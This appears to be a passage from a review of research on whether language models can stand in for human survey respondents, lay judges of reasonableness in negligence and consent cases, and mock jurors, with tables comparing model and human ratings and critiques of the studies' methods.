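The two maps agreed quite well for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, with a rank correlation between real and internal distances of about 0.6 after correcting for picking the best of many places in the model. For race and religion, the correlation was only 0.2 to 0.3. One attention head tracked the real differences for all six combinations of traits, and Qwen3-8B, a model from another family, has a similar head.

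When Robbani then replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the answers moved closer to the new group's real answers by less than 2% of the model's total error. In one example, young adults and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but swapping one description for the other moved the answer by only 1.7 points. A post-trained version of Mistral-7B was nearly as unresponsive, with a change of 3.9%.

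Copying activations from one group's prompt into another's also had little effect. Only the combination of race and ideology showed a clear effect that survived the strictest correction, and its map was among the poorer ones. The combinations with the best maps showed no such effect. A model can therefore contain well-organised information about a group without that information having much influence on its answer.

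The model's internal map of the groups is accurate when averaged over hundreds of questions, but too imprecise to show how one group differs on any one of them. Robbani trained a simple linear predictor on the one attention head that worked for every combination, and its estimates were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But a prediction that ignored the group and used the other groups' average answer to the same question was closer still. Neither the predictor nor the model could rank the groups on a single question much better than chance. Robbani ran the copying experiments on only one fairly small model, so larger models may make more use of what they encode.

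### Profiles with several traits

Real profiles usually have several traits, and most researchers assume that adding more improves the simulation. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this assumption. Among real people, the effects of traits roughly add up. If people over 65 are 10 points above the national average on a question and graduates are 4 points below it, graduates over 65 are usually about 6 points above it.

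To find out whether models combine traits in the same way, the researchers compared the models' errors. A model makes one characteristic error when it simulates older people and another when it simulates graduates. Its error for older graduates should resemble the sum of the two if it uses both traits, or the error for a single trait if it uses only that one.

The single-trait error was the better match in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Because noise affects this test, the researchers calculated how often to expect this result. For GPT-4o mini, the single-trait error would be the better match about 40% of the time if the model used both traits and about 84% if it used only one. The actual figure was 78%, close to what would be expected if the model used only one trait. With three traits, the error resembled the sum of all three in at most 10% of cases.

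Models kept the trait that mattered more to real people only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% by chance. They kept gender too often and dropped race and religion too often, even in a survey about racial issues. Adding traits to a profile therefore adds little to the answer.

Improving estimates for single traits would help more than improving how they are combined. Adding up the real effects of each trait gave an average TVD of 0.062 for groups with two traits, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o mini's own estimates. Adding up GPT-4o mini's single-trait estimates was slightly less accurate than asking it about both traits together.

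### Possible causes

Gaps in the training text may explain some of the unevenness. People write much more about some groups than others, and Ziems and colleagues found that general ability predicted fidelity much better for Canada than for Myanmar or Pakistan. The neglect of race and religion also seems to start with the training text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the base model already dropped race 10.8 percentage points too often, and post-training changed this by less than a point. But scarcity doesn't explain everything, since rare combinations such as Republican atheists were no harder to simulate than common ones once the researchers allowed for the small number of real people in those groups.

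The training text about a group may also have been written by outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that people rarely state their own race or disability when they write, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. They tested this with 3,200 people and four models from 2023. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would.

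When asked about life as a member of a group, the models mostly gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers for White people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect was absent when the models judged whether phrases were toxic, but describing the rater made little difference to those judgments anyway. This is good evidence that models pick up outsiders' views on questions about identity, but weaker evidence that they do so on ordinary survey questions.

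Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also attribute the lack of variety within groups to text prediction, because it rewards the most likely answer. This explanation is less convincing because all four of their models had gone through post-training, which is a more likely cause.

Post-training is the best-supported explanation for exaggerated group differences. In tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, demographic profiles helped nearly all the base models and made results worse for minority groups only after post-training. This fits the Pew test by Grief-Albert and colleagues, in which only the post-trained models exaggerated group differences. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that general post-training also amplifies flattening.

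Post-training may also fix a model's opinion regardless of the profile. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had three post-trained models write arguments for people with different traits on 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. On half of the questions, the arguments took the same side whoever the person was. For example, they always supported the government's right to use video surveillance in public places. Yu and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback, but they didn't test base models, so the opinions may already have been dominant in the pretraining text.

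Finally, the wording of the prompt matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that prompts from 47 papers differ mainly in how they ask the model to take on the role and how they signal the traits. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often produced answers closer to those of Black men than the label "Black man" did, though the match was still incomplete. This fits their explanation, since names appear next to people's own writing much more often than labels do.

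Other changes of wording mostly make answers less stable. When Chen and colleagues rewrote a list of traits as a sentence, about 9% of the two Claude models' answers changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they ran the same prompt twice. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10%. But in Rennard and Xypolopoulos's tests, neither rewording nor telling models to consider both traits made them use more than one.

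### What greater capability improves

Stronger models generally represent groups more accurately. Among the post-trained models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, size correlated strongly with how closely the models' ratings matched people's (*r* = 0.85). GPT-5.5's errors in the Pew surveys were 34% to 38% smaller than GPT-4o mini's. In the five model families that Wang, Shan and Ku tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the group differences. But the best models reproduced about 60% of the differences in the Pew survey, while the regression reproduced 82% from the same information.

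Capability seems to help much less with using the profile. Across the 23 models Occhipinti and colleagues tested, the correlation between size and the benefit of adding a profile was only 0.016. GPT-5.5 still relied on a single trait in 79% of cases, the same as GPT-4o mini. More capable models may even exaggerate more, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher stereotyping index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on both surveys. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help in Yu and colleagues' tests either.

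This pattern suggests that greater capability mainly fills gaps in a model's knowledge of groups and does little to reduce the narrowing caused by post-training. We don't know whether more capable models are less likely to imitate how outsiders portray a group, because Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested only models from 2023.

One result suggests that newer models make more use of the correct profile. For most of the models that Wang, Shan and Ku tested, a stranger's profile improved the overall totals about as much as the respondent's own. For GPT-6.1 Terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, the stranger's profile improved them only a third as much.

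## Simulated lay judgements of what is reasonable

Inaccurate simulation of particular groups matters less when a legal test is based on an ordinary person, and reasonableness is the most common test of that kind. In negligence cases, a defendant who harmed someone by failing to take reasonable care has to compensate the victim. US judges usually leave jurors to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and give them little guidance on what "reasonable" means.

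Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, from standards, such as reasonable care. Anyone with a speedometer can check a speed limit, but sensible people disagree about how quickly a grocery shop should clean up a spill. A good simulation should respond to the same facts as people do, and its answers should vary about as much as theirs. Arbel mainly studied the response to facts, by running three published experiments again on language models. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, studied the variation by asking 26 models and 500 people for numbers such as the right length of a traffic stop.

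### Comparing shifts instead of scores

Two problems make it hard to tell whether a model has learned how ordinary people judge. Its training data may include legal definitions, court decisions or the very study a researcher wants to repeat, so a correct answer may only be recall. Models are also good at predicting what a user hopes to hear, and a prompt that shows two versions of an accident side by side suggests that the answers should differ.

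Arbel's solution copies the randomised trials used to test drugs. Sessions run through a model's programming interface have no memory of one another, so Arbel treats each as a separate subject and randomly assigns it one version of a case. For example, most people take a certain precaution in one version, and few do in the other. The model rates how negligent the defendant was, and Arbel compares the average ratings for the two versions. A model counts as aligned with people if its average rating changes between versions in the same direction as theirs.

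Comparing how ratings shift between conditions avoids having to decide whether a model's "6" means the same as a person's "6". Suppose people rate a defendant at 8 when the precaution is rare and 13 when it is common, while a model gives 12 and 17. The model's ratings are 4 points too high in both cases, but its 5-point shift matches people's. The criterion is loose, however, because a model that moved from 12 to 12.5 would also pass, given enough sessions to make the difference statistically reliable.

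Using separate sessions prevents the model from adjusting its answers in one session to fit those in another. But a model trained on the published result could still shift its answers in the direction of that result, and Arbel accepts that some leakage is possible. As in simulated surveys, extra sessions only give a more precise estimate of the model's own average.

Arbel used eight models from 2025: GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Grok-4-Fast, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Max and Mistral Medium. The negligence study used only seven. The persona prompts were long, and one described Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high-school education who leans Democratic, is married without children and has an IQ of 102. Arbel also ran every experiment without personas. The models answered in their own words, and a second model turned the replies into numbers.

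### Custom and cost in negligence

Economists and many law textbooks explain negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the increase in the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. If a $100 precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $50,000 accident, *P* × *L* is $500, and it is negligent to skip it. A rival view is that people judge by custom and blame those who omit what most others do.

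The legal scholar and psychologist Christopher Brett Jaeger tested both views in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021). In two experiments, 210 people read short accident cases in which the defendant had not taken a precaution. The cases varied in whether the precaution was common or rare and whether it was worth its cost under Hand's formula. How common the precaution was had a large effect on the negligence ratings, but whether it was worth its cost had no statistically significant effect. Arbel repeated the study with simulated respondents, using the same rating scale from 0 to 21.

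| Source of the ratings | Rise when the precaution was common | Rise when it was worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| All models, with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| All models, without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |
| Mistral Medium | 7.42 | 1.69 |

Custom and cost shifted the models' judgements in the same direction as people's. Custom mattered more than cost for people and for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel takes this as evidence that the models learned from how people talk about carelessness, since textbooks would have taught them to put cost first. The models' response to cost is also some evidence that they were not simply recalling the 2021 study, because a model repeating the study's conclusion would have ignored cost.

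The models were less accurate about the size of these effects. With personas, they responded about twice as strongly as people did to custom and about four times as strongly to cost. Taken together, their estimates of the effects were off by about 4.7 points on custom and 3.3 on cost. A program that gave every case the same rating would be off by 4.98 and 1.11, so the models were little better than this baseline on custom and much worse on cost. Mistral Medium was the exception, with errors of 2.44 and 0.58.

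Personas cut the average error on the cost effect from 5.64 points to 3.30 but raised the error on the custom effect from 3.52 to 4.72. One possible explanation is that a default assistant answers more like someone who has read the textbooks, and a persona moves it toward lay opinion in general, including on the importance of custom, to which it was already too sensitive. Arbel also allows that the personas may only have added random noise.

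How closely Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people depended on the effect measured. Its response to custom, 6.23 points, was within the 95% confidence interval for people (3.38 to 6.58) and closer to the human average than Mistral Medium's. But it responded more strongly to cost than to custom, whereas people did the opposite.

The paper's first version, *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, reported the same experiment on twelve models and found the opposite error, with models responding less strongly than people. People's ratings rose by about 5 points when a precaution was common, but the closest model's rose by only 2.6 with personas and 4.6 without. For most of those models, the precaution's cost made no significant difference. The change between versions may come from the models or from differences in procedure. Either way, a researcher who doubled the models' responses to correct the error in the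 first version would have made the later version's results much worse by applying the same correction.

### How far to trust the human figure for cost

The models' largest proportional error was on cost, where the human estimate is also least certain (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.56). Arbel suggests two explanations for the mismatch: the models may have learned the legal doctrine that cost should matter, or people may be somewhat sensitive to cost but Jaeger's sample was too small to show it.

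Later evidence suggests that people do respond to cost. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025, *Yale Law Journal*) reports five experiments with 1,046 people, who learned the burden, probability and loss in a case but nothing about custom. In one, a farmer chose a cheaper method that could cause a landslide and destroy a neighbour's barn. The safer method cost either $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. Only the $6 precaution was worth its cost, whatever the chance of a landslide and the value of the barn.

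On a scale from 1 to 8, participants rated the farmer's negligence at 5.95 when the safer method was worth its cost and 4.35 when it wasn't. In a second case, the owner of a cricket field had not put up netting, and a ball injured someone in the park next door. The corresponding ratings were 7.00 and 6.17. Other researchers had found in 2022 that mock jurors were more likely to blame a farmer for spraying his trees when the expected harm to his neighbours' trees was greater than his gain.

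The effects can be roughly compared as shares of their rating scales. Cost moved people's ratings by about 5% of the scale in the 2021 data, and by 23% and 12% in the two later cases. It moved the ratings of Arbel's models by 21%, which is within the range of the human results.

The small human sample may explain part of the models' apparent error, but probably not all of it. Jaeger's later experiments used extreme costs to make any effect as large as possible, and in the first three the evidence for a cost effect was limited to individual defendants and did not extend to a company. More importantly, Jaeger suspects that information about custom overpowered cost in 2021. If so, people who know what is customary do pay little attention to cost, and the models, which also had that information, should have done the same. Even the top of the human interval, 2.56, is well below the models' 4.41.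 Rerunning the original cases with more people, as Arbel suggests, would settle how much of the error comes from the small sample.

The later experiments also found that people rated the farmer as more negligent when a landslide was likely (5.63) than when it was unlikely (4.67), beyond what Hand's formula would predict. When people read that spending $100,000 would have prevented a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of only $800, 44% still found the farmer negligent. Arbel's cases vary only whether the precaution was worth its cost, so they can't show whether probability affects the models' judgements in the same way.

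People were not good at reporting what had influenced them. They rated the burden, the probability and the size of the loss as about equally important, at 6.4 to 6.9 out of 9, but the size of the loss, which was the barn's value, had made no difference to their judgements. This is a good reason to measure shifts in judgement, as Arbel does, instead of asking people or models to explain themselves.

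### Consent to a deceptive sale

The second replication tested a stranger finding from *Commonsense Consent* (2020), by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers. In the study's scenario, a customer buys a product only to collect reward points for a trip and plans to give it to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the product is, selling a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but lies about the points.

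The points were the reason for buying, so people understandably thought the lie about them mattered more to the customer. But they also thought the customer had consented more in that version. Legal doctrine would suggest the opposite, because a lie that matters more should undermine consent more. Ordinary people seem to ask whether the customer agreed to the thing itself and treat the terms as secondary.

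Arbel gave the scenario to 202 simulated people on each of eight models. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered: people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered: models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| How far the customer consented: people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| How far the customer consented: models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Seven of the eight models gave higher consent ratings when the lie was about the points, and seven of eight rated that lie as more important. Arbel calculates that a result this good on either measure would arise by chance only 3.5% of the time. The true probability is probably higher, because the calculation treats the models as eight independent tests. The models were trained on overlapping text, and Bang and colleagues found that strong models usually err in the same direction on survey questions.

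On consent, the models' ratings shifted only about a third as much as people's between the two versions, and they were much too low in both. Where people's ratings were near the middle of the scale, the models' ratings indicated hardly any consent. Arbel speculates that post-training has made the models strict about consent in general. That is plausible, since developers have good reason to train an assistant that way, but the study included no base models for comparison.

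Without personas, the models rated the lie about the points at the very top of the scale 73% of the time. Personas cut this to 42% but had little effect on the low consent ratings.

To rank the models, Arbel combined the two shifts into one distance:

*d* = √[(Δ*c* − Δ*c*ₕ)² + (Δ*i* − Δ*i*ₕ)²].

Δ*c* and Δ*i* are the model's shifts in consent and importance between the two versions, and the same symbols with *h* are the human shifts, 1.04 and 0.85. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. As a baseline, a program that gave identical ratings in both versions would have a distance of 1.34.

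| Model, with personas | Distance from the human shifts |
|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.65 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.91 |
| Mistral Medium | 1.05 |
| Identical ratings in both versions | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.27 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 did worse than the program that ignores the lie, largely because they greatly exaggerated how much more the points mattered.

### Hidden fees, and whether models answer like lawyers

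A regulator cannot use shifts in answers to estimate what share of the public would feel cheated by a contract, because that share depends on the level of the answers. Arbel's third study therefore compared levels, using an experiment in which Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked lay people and people with legal training the same questions.

In the scenario, a consumer hears and reads that there will be no fees, then finds a $2.99 charge on every payment, which only the fine print authorises. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far the consumer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Lay people were more inclined than the legally trained group to think the consumer had consented and a court would enforce the fee.

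All eight models put enforceability first, consent second and fairness last, as lay people did. The legally trained group had the same order, so the ranking does not show which group's opinions the models were reproducing. Arbel also compared the ratings themselves, measuring how far each model's three averages were from those of each human group. Five models were closer to lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained group. A five-to-three split could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.36).

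The models came closest to lay people on whether a court would enforce the fee. Their fairness ratings were clearly lower than lay people's. Personas brought six of the eight models closer to lay opinion, by about 0.3 points on each question. The lay group used as the benchmark was small, at 56 people according to Arbel.

This matters because Arbel envisions judges using models to check their own intuitions. A judge who asks a model what consumers think and gets something like a lawyer's opinion would be worse off than with no answer, because the opinion would look like independent confirmation.

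### No model is best throughout

The best model varied by task. Mistral Medium came closest to human judgements in the negligence study, and Grok-4-Fast came closest in the consent study, although Arbel's summary names Kimi K2 as the closest on consent. Mistral Medium was fairly close on consent, but on hidden fees it was one of three models that leaned toward the legally trained group.

Changing the prompt also changed the ranking of the models. When Arbel removed the personas from the consent study, GPT-5 Chat came first with a distance of 0.89, and Mistral Medium and Kimi K2 tied for second at 1.07. In the negligence study, GPT-5 Chat had been an outlier, with a very large response to custom.

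General capability doesn't explain these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's strongest model for most of 2025, but it reversed the order of custom and cost, showed no higher consent when the lie was about the points, and was closer to the legally trained group on fees. The study covered only eight models, all fairly strong, so it is a poor test of whether capability helps. It does show that a model's good result on one legal question is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

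Arbel concludes that simulated respondents are better at showing what matters to people than how much it matters. A regulator could use them to choose between two versions of a warning label, but not to predict that a new label would raise an average rating from 3.2 to 3.8. This is a fair reading of the evidence, which covers only a handful of effects that researchers had already measured and published. It is less clear how often the models would find the right direction for an effect that nobody has measured, or correctly show that a fact makes no difference.

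Arbel also notes that legal tests differ in how much lay opinion should count. Whether an advertisement would mislead ordinary consumers is mostly a factual question, and a simulation could help answer it. Which precautions are worth their cost is a question about what people ought to do, and a faithful simulation of public opinion would not settle it. Most negligence cases involve both kinds of question. Jurors also hear evidence and deliberate, which these short scenarios leave out.

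### Putting numbers on reasonableness

Patel and colleagues used simpler questions, which had no story and needed only a number as an answer. Thirteen of the 25 came from a 2018 survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, and the other twelve were new. The questions covered, for example, how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, how many weeks a suspect should wait for trial and how much a city should charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park. The instructions were to give the "legally reasonable" quantity, as if for a legal purpose.

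Only about half of the 500 people saw these instructions. The rest gave the ideal quantity instead, so the main comparison uses answers from about 250 people. Each of the 26 models answered each question 20 times at a temperature of 1, without a persona and with an instruction not to explain its reasoning. The team pooled all the models' answers, which gave about 500 per question.

Many of the typical model answers were close to the human ones. Patel and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model answer would be larger than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 means no tendency to answer higher or lower. This probability was between 0.50 and 0.55 on six questions, including one about the reasonable delay to a building project, and below 0.2 or above 0.8 on only four. Some of the differences between the median answers were still large.

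| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

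For immigrant detention, the models' median was nine times as long as people's, and a model's answer exceeded a person's 94% of the time. Patel and colleagues write that the models' typical answers were never wildly different from people's, but that seems too generous here.

The researchers describe the models as leaning toward governments and companies, but they didn't design the questions to test this and call the finding preliminary. Some answers lean the other way. The models tended to set a lower price than people did for a permit to demonstrate, and to tolerate fewer data breaches at technology companies.

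A simpler explanation for some of the gaps is that the models were repeating the law. US immigration law gives the government a standard period of 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and the models' median answer was also 90 days. On notice from a landlord, almost all the models answered 24 hours, the legal minimum in many states. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the training text contained answers to questions of this kind. But for several of their questions, there is a well-established legal number that most lay people wouldn't know. A model that gives this number may answer the legal question well, but it simulates public opinion poorly. The same confusion about whose view to give appears in Arbel's study of hidden fees.

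### Too little disagreement on most questions

Patel and colleagues compared the spread of the answers with a Brown–Forsythe test, which checks whether one group's answers typically fall further from their own median than the other group's do. The difference was statistically significant on 20 of the 25 questions. Removing extreme answers beforehand narrowed the human spread, so if anything the test understates the difference.

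For 22 of the questions, the paper measures spread as the median distance of the answers from their own median. The spread was smaller among the models than among people on 13 questions, equal on four and larger on five. For the price of a demonstration permit, it was $75 among people and $0 among the models, at least half of whose answers were exactly $50. For immigrant detention, it was 8 days among people and 60 among the models.

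Where the spread did collapse, the models in effect turned a standard into a rule. Besides the $50 permit and the 24 hours' notice, their answers clustered on 5% of profits for car safety, no data breaches and a 12-month ban on working for competitors. Post-training is one likely reason for this. A lawyer relying on these simulations could mistake a question that divides the public for a settled one. If all simulated respondents say that 24 hours' notice is reasonable, a landlord who gave 20 hours will appear to have no chance, although many real jurors might have sided with the landlord.

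### A slight lean toward some groups

Because the models had no personas, their answers show whose views they reproduce by default. Patel and colleagues combined each group's typical answers to the 25 questions into one profile and compared it with the models' profile using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern.

| Groups compared | Similarity to the models |
|---|---|
| Men / women | 0.702 / 0.695 |
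| White / non-white | 0.702 / 0.686 |
| Aged 45 and over / under 45 | 0.706 / 0.691 |
| Bachelor's degree or more / less education | 0.706 / 0.687 |

In every model family, the models were slightly closer to respondents who were male, white, older or more educated. Similarly, in the ratings Occhipinti and colleagues collected, models without a profile came closest to white and college-educated people.

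The differences are very small, however, and the statistical tests make them look more certain than they are. The tests compared thousands of random draws from the same answers, and enough draws can make any difference significant without adding anyone to the survey. Only about 65 of the people who gave reasonable quantities were not white, so a second survey could easily find a smaller gap, or none.

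The groups of people also barely disagreed with each other. When the 25 questions were tested separately, the groups differed reliably on only three. People with more and less education differed on attorneys' fees, and men and women differed on interest rates and the price of a permit. All the model families were closer to the more educated group on fees, and four were closer to men on interest rates. These quantities have little political charge, so the results may not extend to subjects such as sexual harassment or police stops, where legal scholars expect people's views of what is reasonable to differ most.

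### What pooling the models hides

Pooling 26 models makes the results hard to apply, because anyone using a simulation will normally use one model. The pool ranged from small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, to large ones, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Patel and colleagues give no accuracy figure for any of them. If the large models were close to people and the small ones far away, or the reverse, the pooled median would not show it.

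Pooling also mixes variation between models with variation among a single model's answers. If half the models always said an immigrant may be detained for 30 days and the other half always said 180, the pooled answers would be widely spread, but a researcher who asked only one model would see no disagreement. The large spread on detention could have arisen in this way. Most individual models therefore probably vary less than the pooled figures suggest. The 500 or so answers per question also come from only 26 models, so they are less informative than answers from 500 different people.

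None of the 26 models or Arbel's eight is newer than 2025. Patel and colleagues could use their existing answers to learn something about the effect of capability, because their pool includes several model families in more than one size. For example, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano each answered the same 25 questions 20 times. Scoring them separately against the human answers would show whether the larger versions come closer.

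## Simulated jurors compared with mock juries

Jurors have to weigh evidence against a particular defendant, which the short scenarios in the reasonableness studies did not require. Mock juries come closer to that task because researchers describe a criminal case to ordinary people and ask how strong the evidence is or whether they would convict. The researchers can then give a language model the same materials and compare the answers.

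### One confession in four wordings

Harrington and Stillwell recruited about 1,200 US adults eligible for federal jury service and asked them to imagine a joint trial of two men, George and William, for armed robbery. In the scenario, the prosecution presents a police interview in which George confesses. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the interview made them to find William guilty.

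Each participant saw one of four versions of George's confession, adapted from Supreme Court cases. In three of them, George says he committed the robbery with "William", with "the other person" or with a blank in place of the name. In the fourth, George's words implicate William only when combined with William's own testimony. The wording matters because a defendant has a right to question the witnesses against him, and George does not testify. Courts therefore have to decide whether the jury may hear the confession if William's name is removed. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court accepted a confession that used "the other person".

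GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then rated the same confessions. Each prompt gave one real participant's sex, ethnicity, party, income and education. The first two rows of the table are benchmarks based on the human ratings.

| Source of the predicted rating | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| The average human rating, for everyone | 2.03 | 0 |
| Another participant chosen at random (estimate) | about 2.9 | 0 |
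| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell compare the models only with the first benchmark and conclude that even GPT-4.1 is less accurate than real jurors. But 2.03 points is the average distance between a person's rating and the group's mean, and a real juror standing in for another would not give the mean. If ratings follow a normal distribution, two people chosen at random differ on average by √2 times that distance, or about 2.9 points. For any other distribution, the average difference is between 2.03 and 4.06 points.

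By this estimate, GPT-4.1 predicted a juror's rating slightly better than another juror would have, Gemini did about as well as another juror, and Claude did worse. But a model that exactly reproduced the distribution of human responses would also miss by about 2.9 points, so GPT-4.1's error of 2.52 probably means that its ratings varied too little.

The signed errors are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the choice of benchmark. Gemini overrated the confession and Claude underrated it, both by much more than chance would explain.

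Claude's error came almost entirely from two of the four versions. In the versions with "the other person" and the blank, people's average rating was about 6.3 and Claude's was 1.9. In the other two, people's average was about 5.9 and Claude's about 5.4. These figures combine the paper's averages for each education group, weighted by group size. Adding 2.34 points to every Claude rating would remove the overall bias but leave the first pair about two points too low and the second almost two points too high.

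This is a serious error for a lawyer, because these two versions are the ones that test whether removing a name protects a defendant. Most people seem to have worked out that William was the missing person, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini usually did too. Claude instead took the wording literally, and one of its explanations included the claim that George's words provided "no evidence linking William to the robbery". A defence lawyer who tested the redaction on Claude would have been much too confident in it.

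Claude and Gemini were reasoning models and GPT-4.1 was not, so Harrington and Stillwell suggest that Claude and Gemini overthought the task. That is consistent with the weak effect of reasoning on survey fidelity, but the study can't establish it because the three models come from different companies and differ in too many other ways.

### Differences between groups of jurors

The paper's figures are poor evidence that Gemini exaggerates group differences, because they are inconsistent. The paper reports that Gemini put 2.29 points between White and Black jurors, compared with 0.73 among real people. But its table lists Gemini's signed error as +0.73 for White jurors and +0.82 for Black jurors, so Gemini's gap must have been within 0.09 points of the human one. The paper also gives two values for Gemini's gap between Republicans and Democrats, 1.59 and −0.17, and only the second is consistent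 with the table.

The gaps between human groups are also too uncertain to judge the models by. Black participants gave an average rating of 6.25 and Hispanic participants 5.78, a gap of 0.47 points. Claude's simulated jurors averaged 3.81 in both groups, and GPT-4.1's signed errors imply that its Hispanic jurors gave higher ratings than its Black jurors. But there were only 178 Black and 113 Hispanic participants, so the human gap has a margin of error of about 0.6 points and the real difference could be zero.

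Harrington and Stillwell also found that GPT-4.1 sometimes gave everyone in a group the same score. When the confession named William, every Black juror received a 9, as did all jurors with an associate degree, all those with only a high-school diploma and all those earning between $50,000 and $100,000. They interpret this as identity determining the answer. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 gave a 9 to nearly everybody who read that version, since groups defined by different traits all received the same score. If so, the scores varied too little, and the jurors' profiles had too little influence on them rather than too much.

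### A model retrained on the jurors' answers

Harrington and Stillwell then retrained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on their own survey and report large gains. Their training examples paired each question with its mean or most common human answer. This trains a model to give the typical answer but not to reproduce how much people disagree, so it could reduce the signed error and still produce twelve jurors who give similar answers.

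The test of the new model was also weak because it had no validation set, meaning answers kept out of training. Without one, nobody can tell whether the model learned how jurors judge confessions or memorised the averages for these four. Harrington and Stillwell write that a larger dataset would let them set one aside.

A footnote gives an average error of 0.31 points, but it is unclear whether the model achieved this or might do so with more data. The figure is not comparable with GPT-4.1's 2.52. A model that always gives the average answer is off by about two points for individual jurors, so 0.31 is almost certainly a distance from group averages. GPT-4.1 does well on that measure without retraining. Across the 19 larger demographic groups in the paper's tables, its average rating was only 0.21 points from the human average, although pooling the four confessions lets errors in opposite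 directions cancel out.

### Ratings of guilt and verdicts

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, used fuller trial materials and asked for a verdict as well as a rating. They repeated a 2023 experiment by Bailey Fraser and colleagues, in which mock jurors read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the event and the accusation (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, each judged every version 32 times.

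| Source of the ratings | Average probability of guilt (0–100) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58.8 | 22.1 to 31.9, depending on the version |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 2.7 |
| o1 | 66.6 | 11.8 |

The models rated guilt as more likely than people did, but they convicted in 21% of runs, compared with 49% for people. Whether they seem harsher or more lenient than real jurors would therefore depend on whether a lawyer asked them for ratings or verdicts.

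Sun and colleagues infer that the models required stronger proof than people did, and the ratings and verdicts support this. People's average rating was about 59 and half of them convicted, so their threshold for convicting was probably near 60. With that threshold, the models would have convicted in well over half of their runs. The models may have taken the instruction about reasonable doubt more literally than people do.

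The 21% figure also combines models that differed greatly. The paper's text reports no significant difference in their verdicts, but its regression table shows that Claude's odds of convicting were only about 1% to 2% of o1's. Claude almost never convicted, so the other two models must have convicted in roughly 30% of runs.

Claude's ratings varied least, with a standard deviation about a tenth of people's. This may be partly because the team ran Claude at a temperature of 0.5 and the OpenAI models at 1.0. The models' standard deviations also include differences between the 24 versions, while the human ones describe people who read the same version. Simulated jurors who read the same version therefore disagree even less than the table suggests.

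The models reproduced the two clearest human effects, as they were more likely to convict White defendants and defendants with several accusers. Five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds of conviction by 18. But the models also responded to two details that had no robust effect on people. The odds of conviction were 25% higher for the dentist than for the landscaper, and 60% higher after a 5-year delay than after a 35-year one. The models' answers varied so little that even small shifts were statistically significant, so these results do not show that the models were more biased than people on either point.

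The effects also differed between models. GPT-4o and o1 gave White defendants higher ratings, while Claude showed no significant effect of race. Sun and colleagues expected o1 to be the least biased because of its stronger reasoning, but it was the most affected by the number of accusers and the delay.

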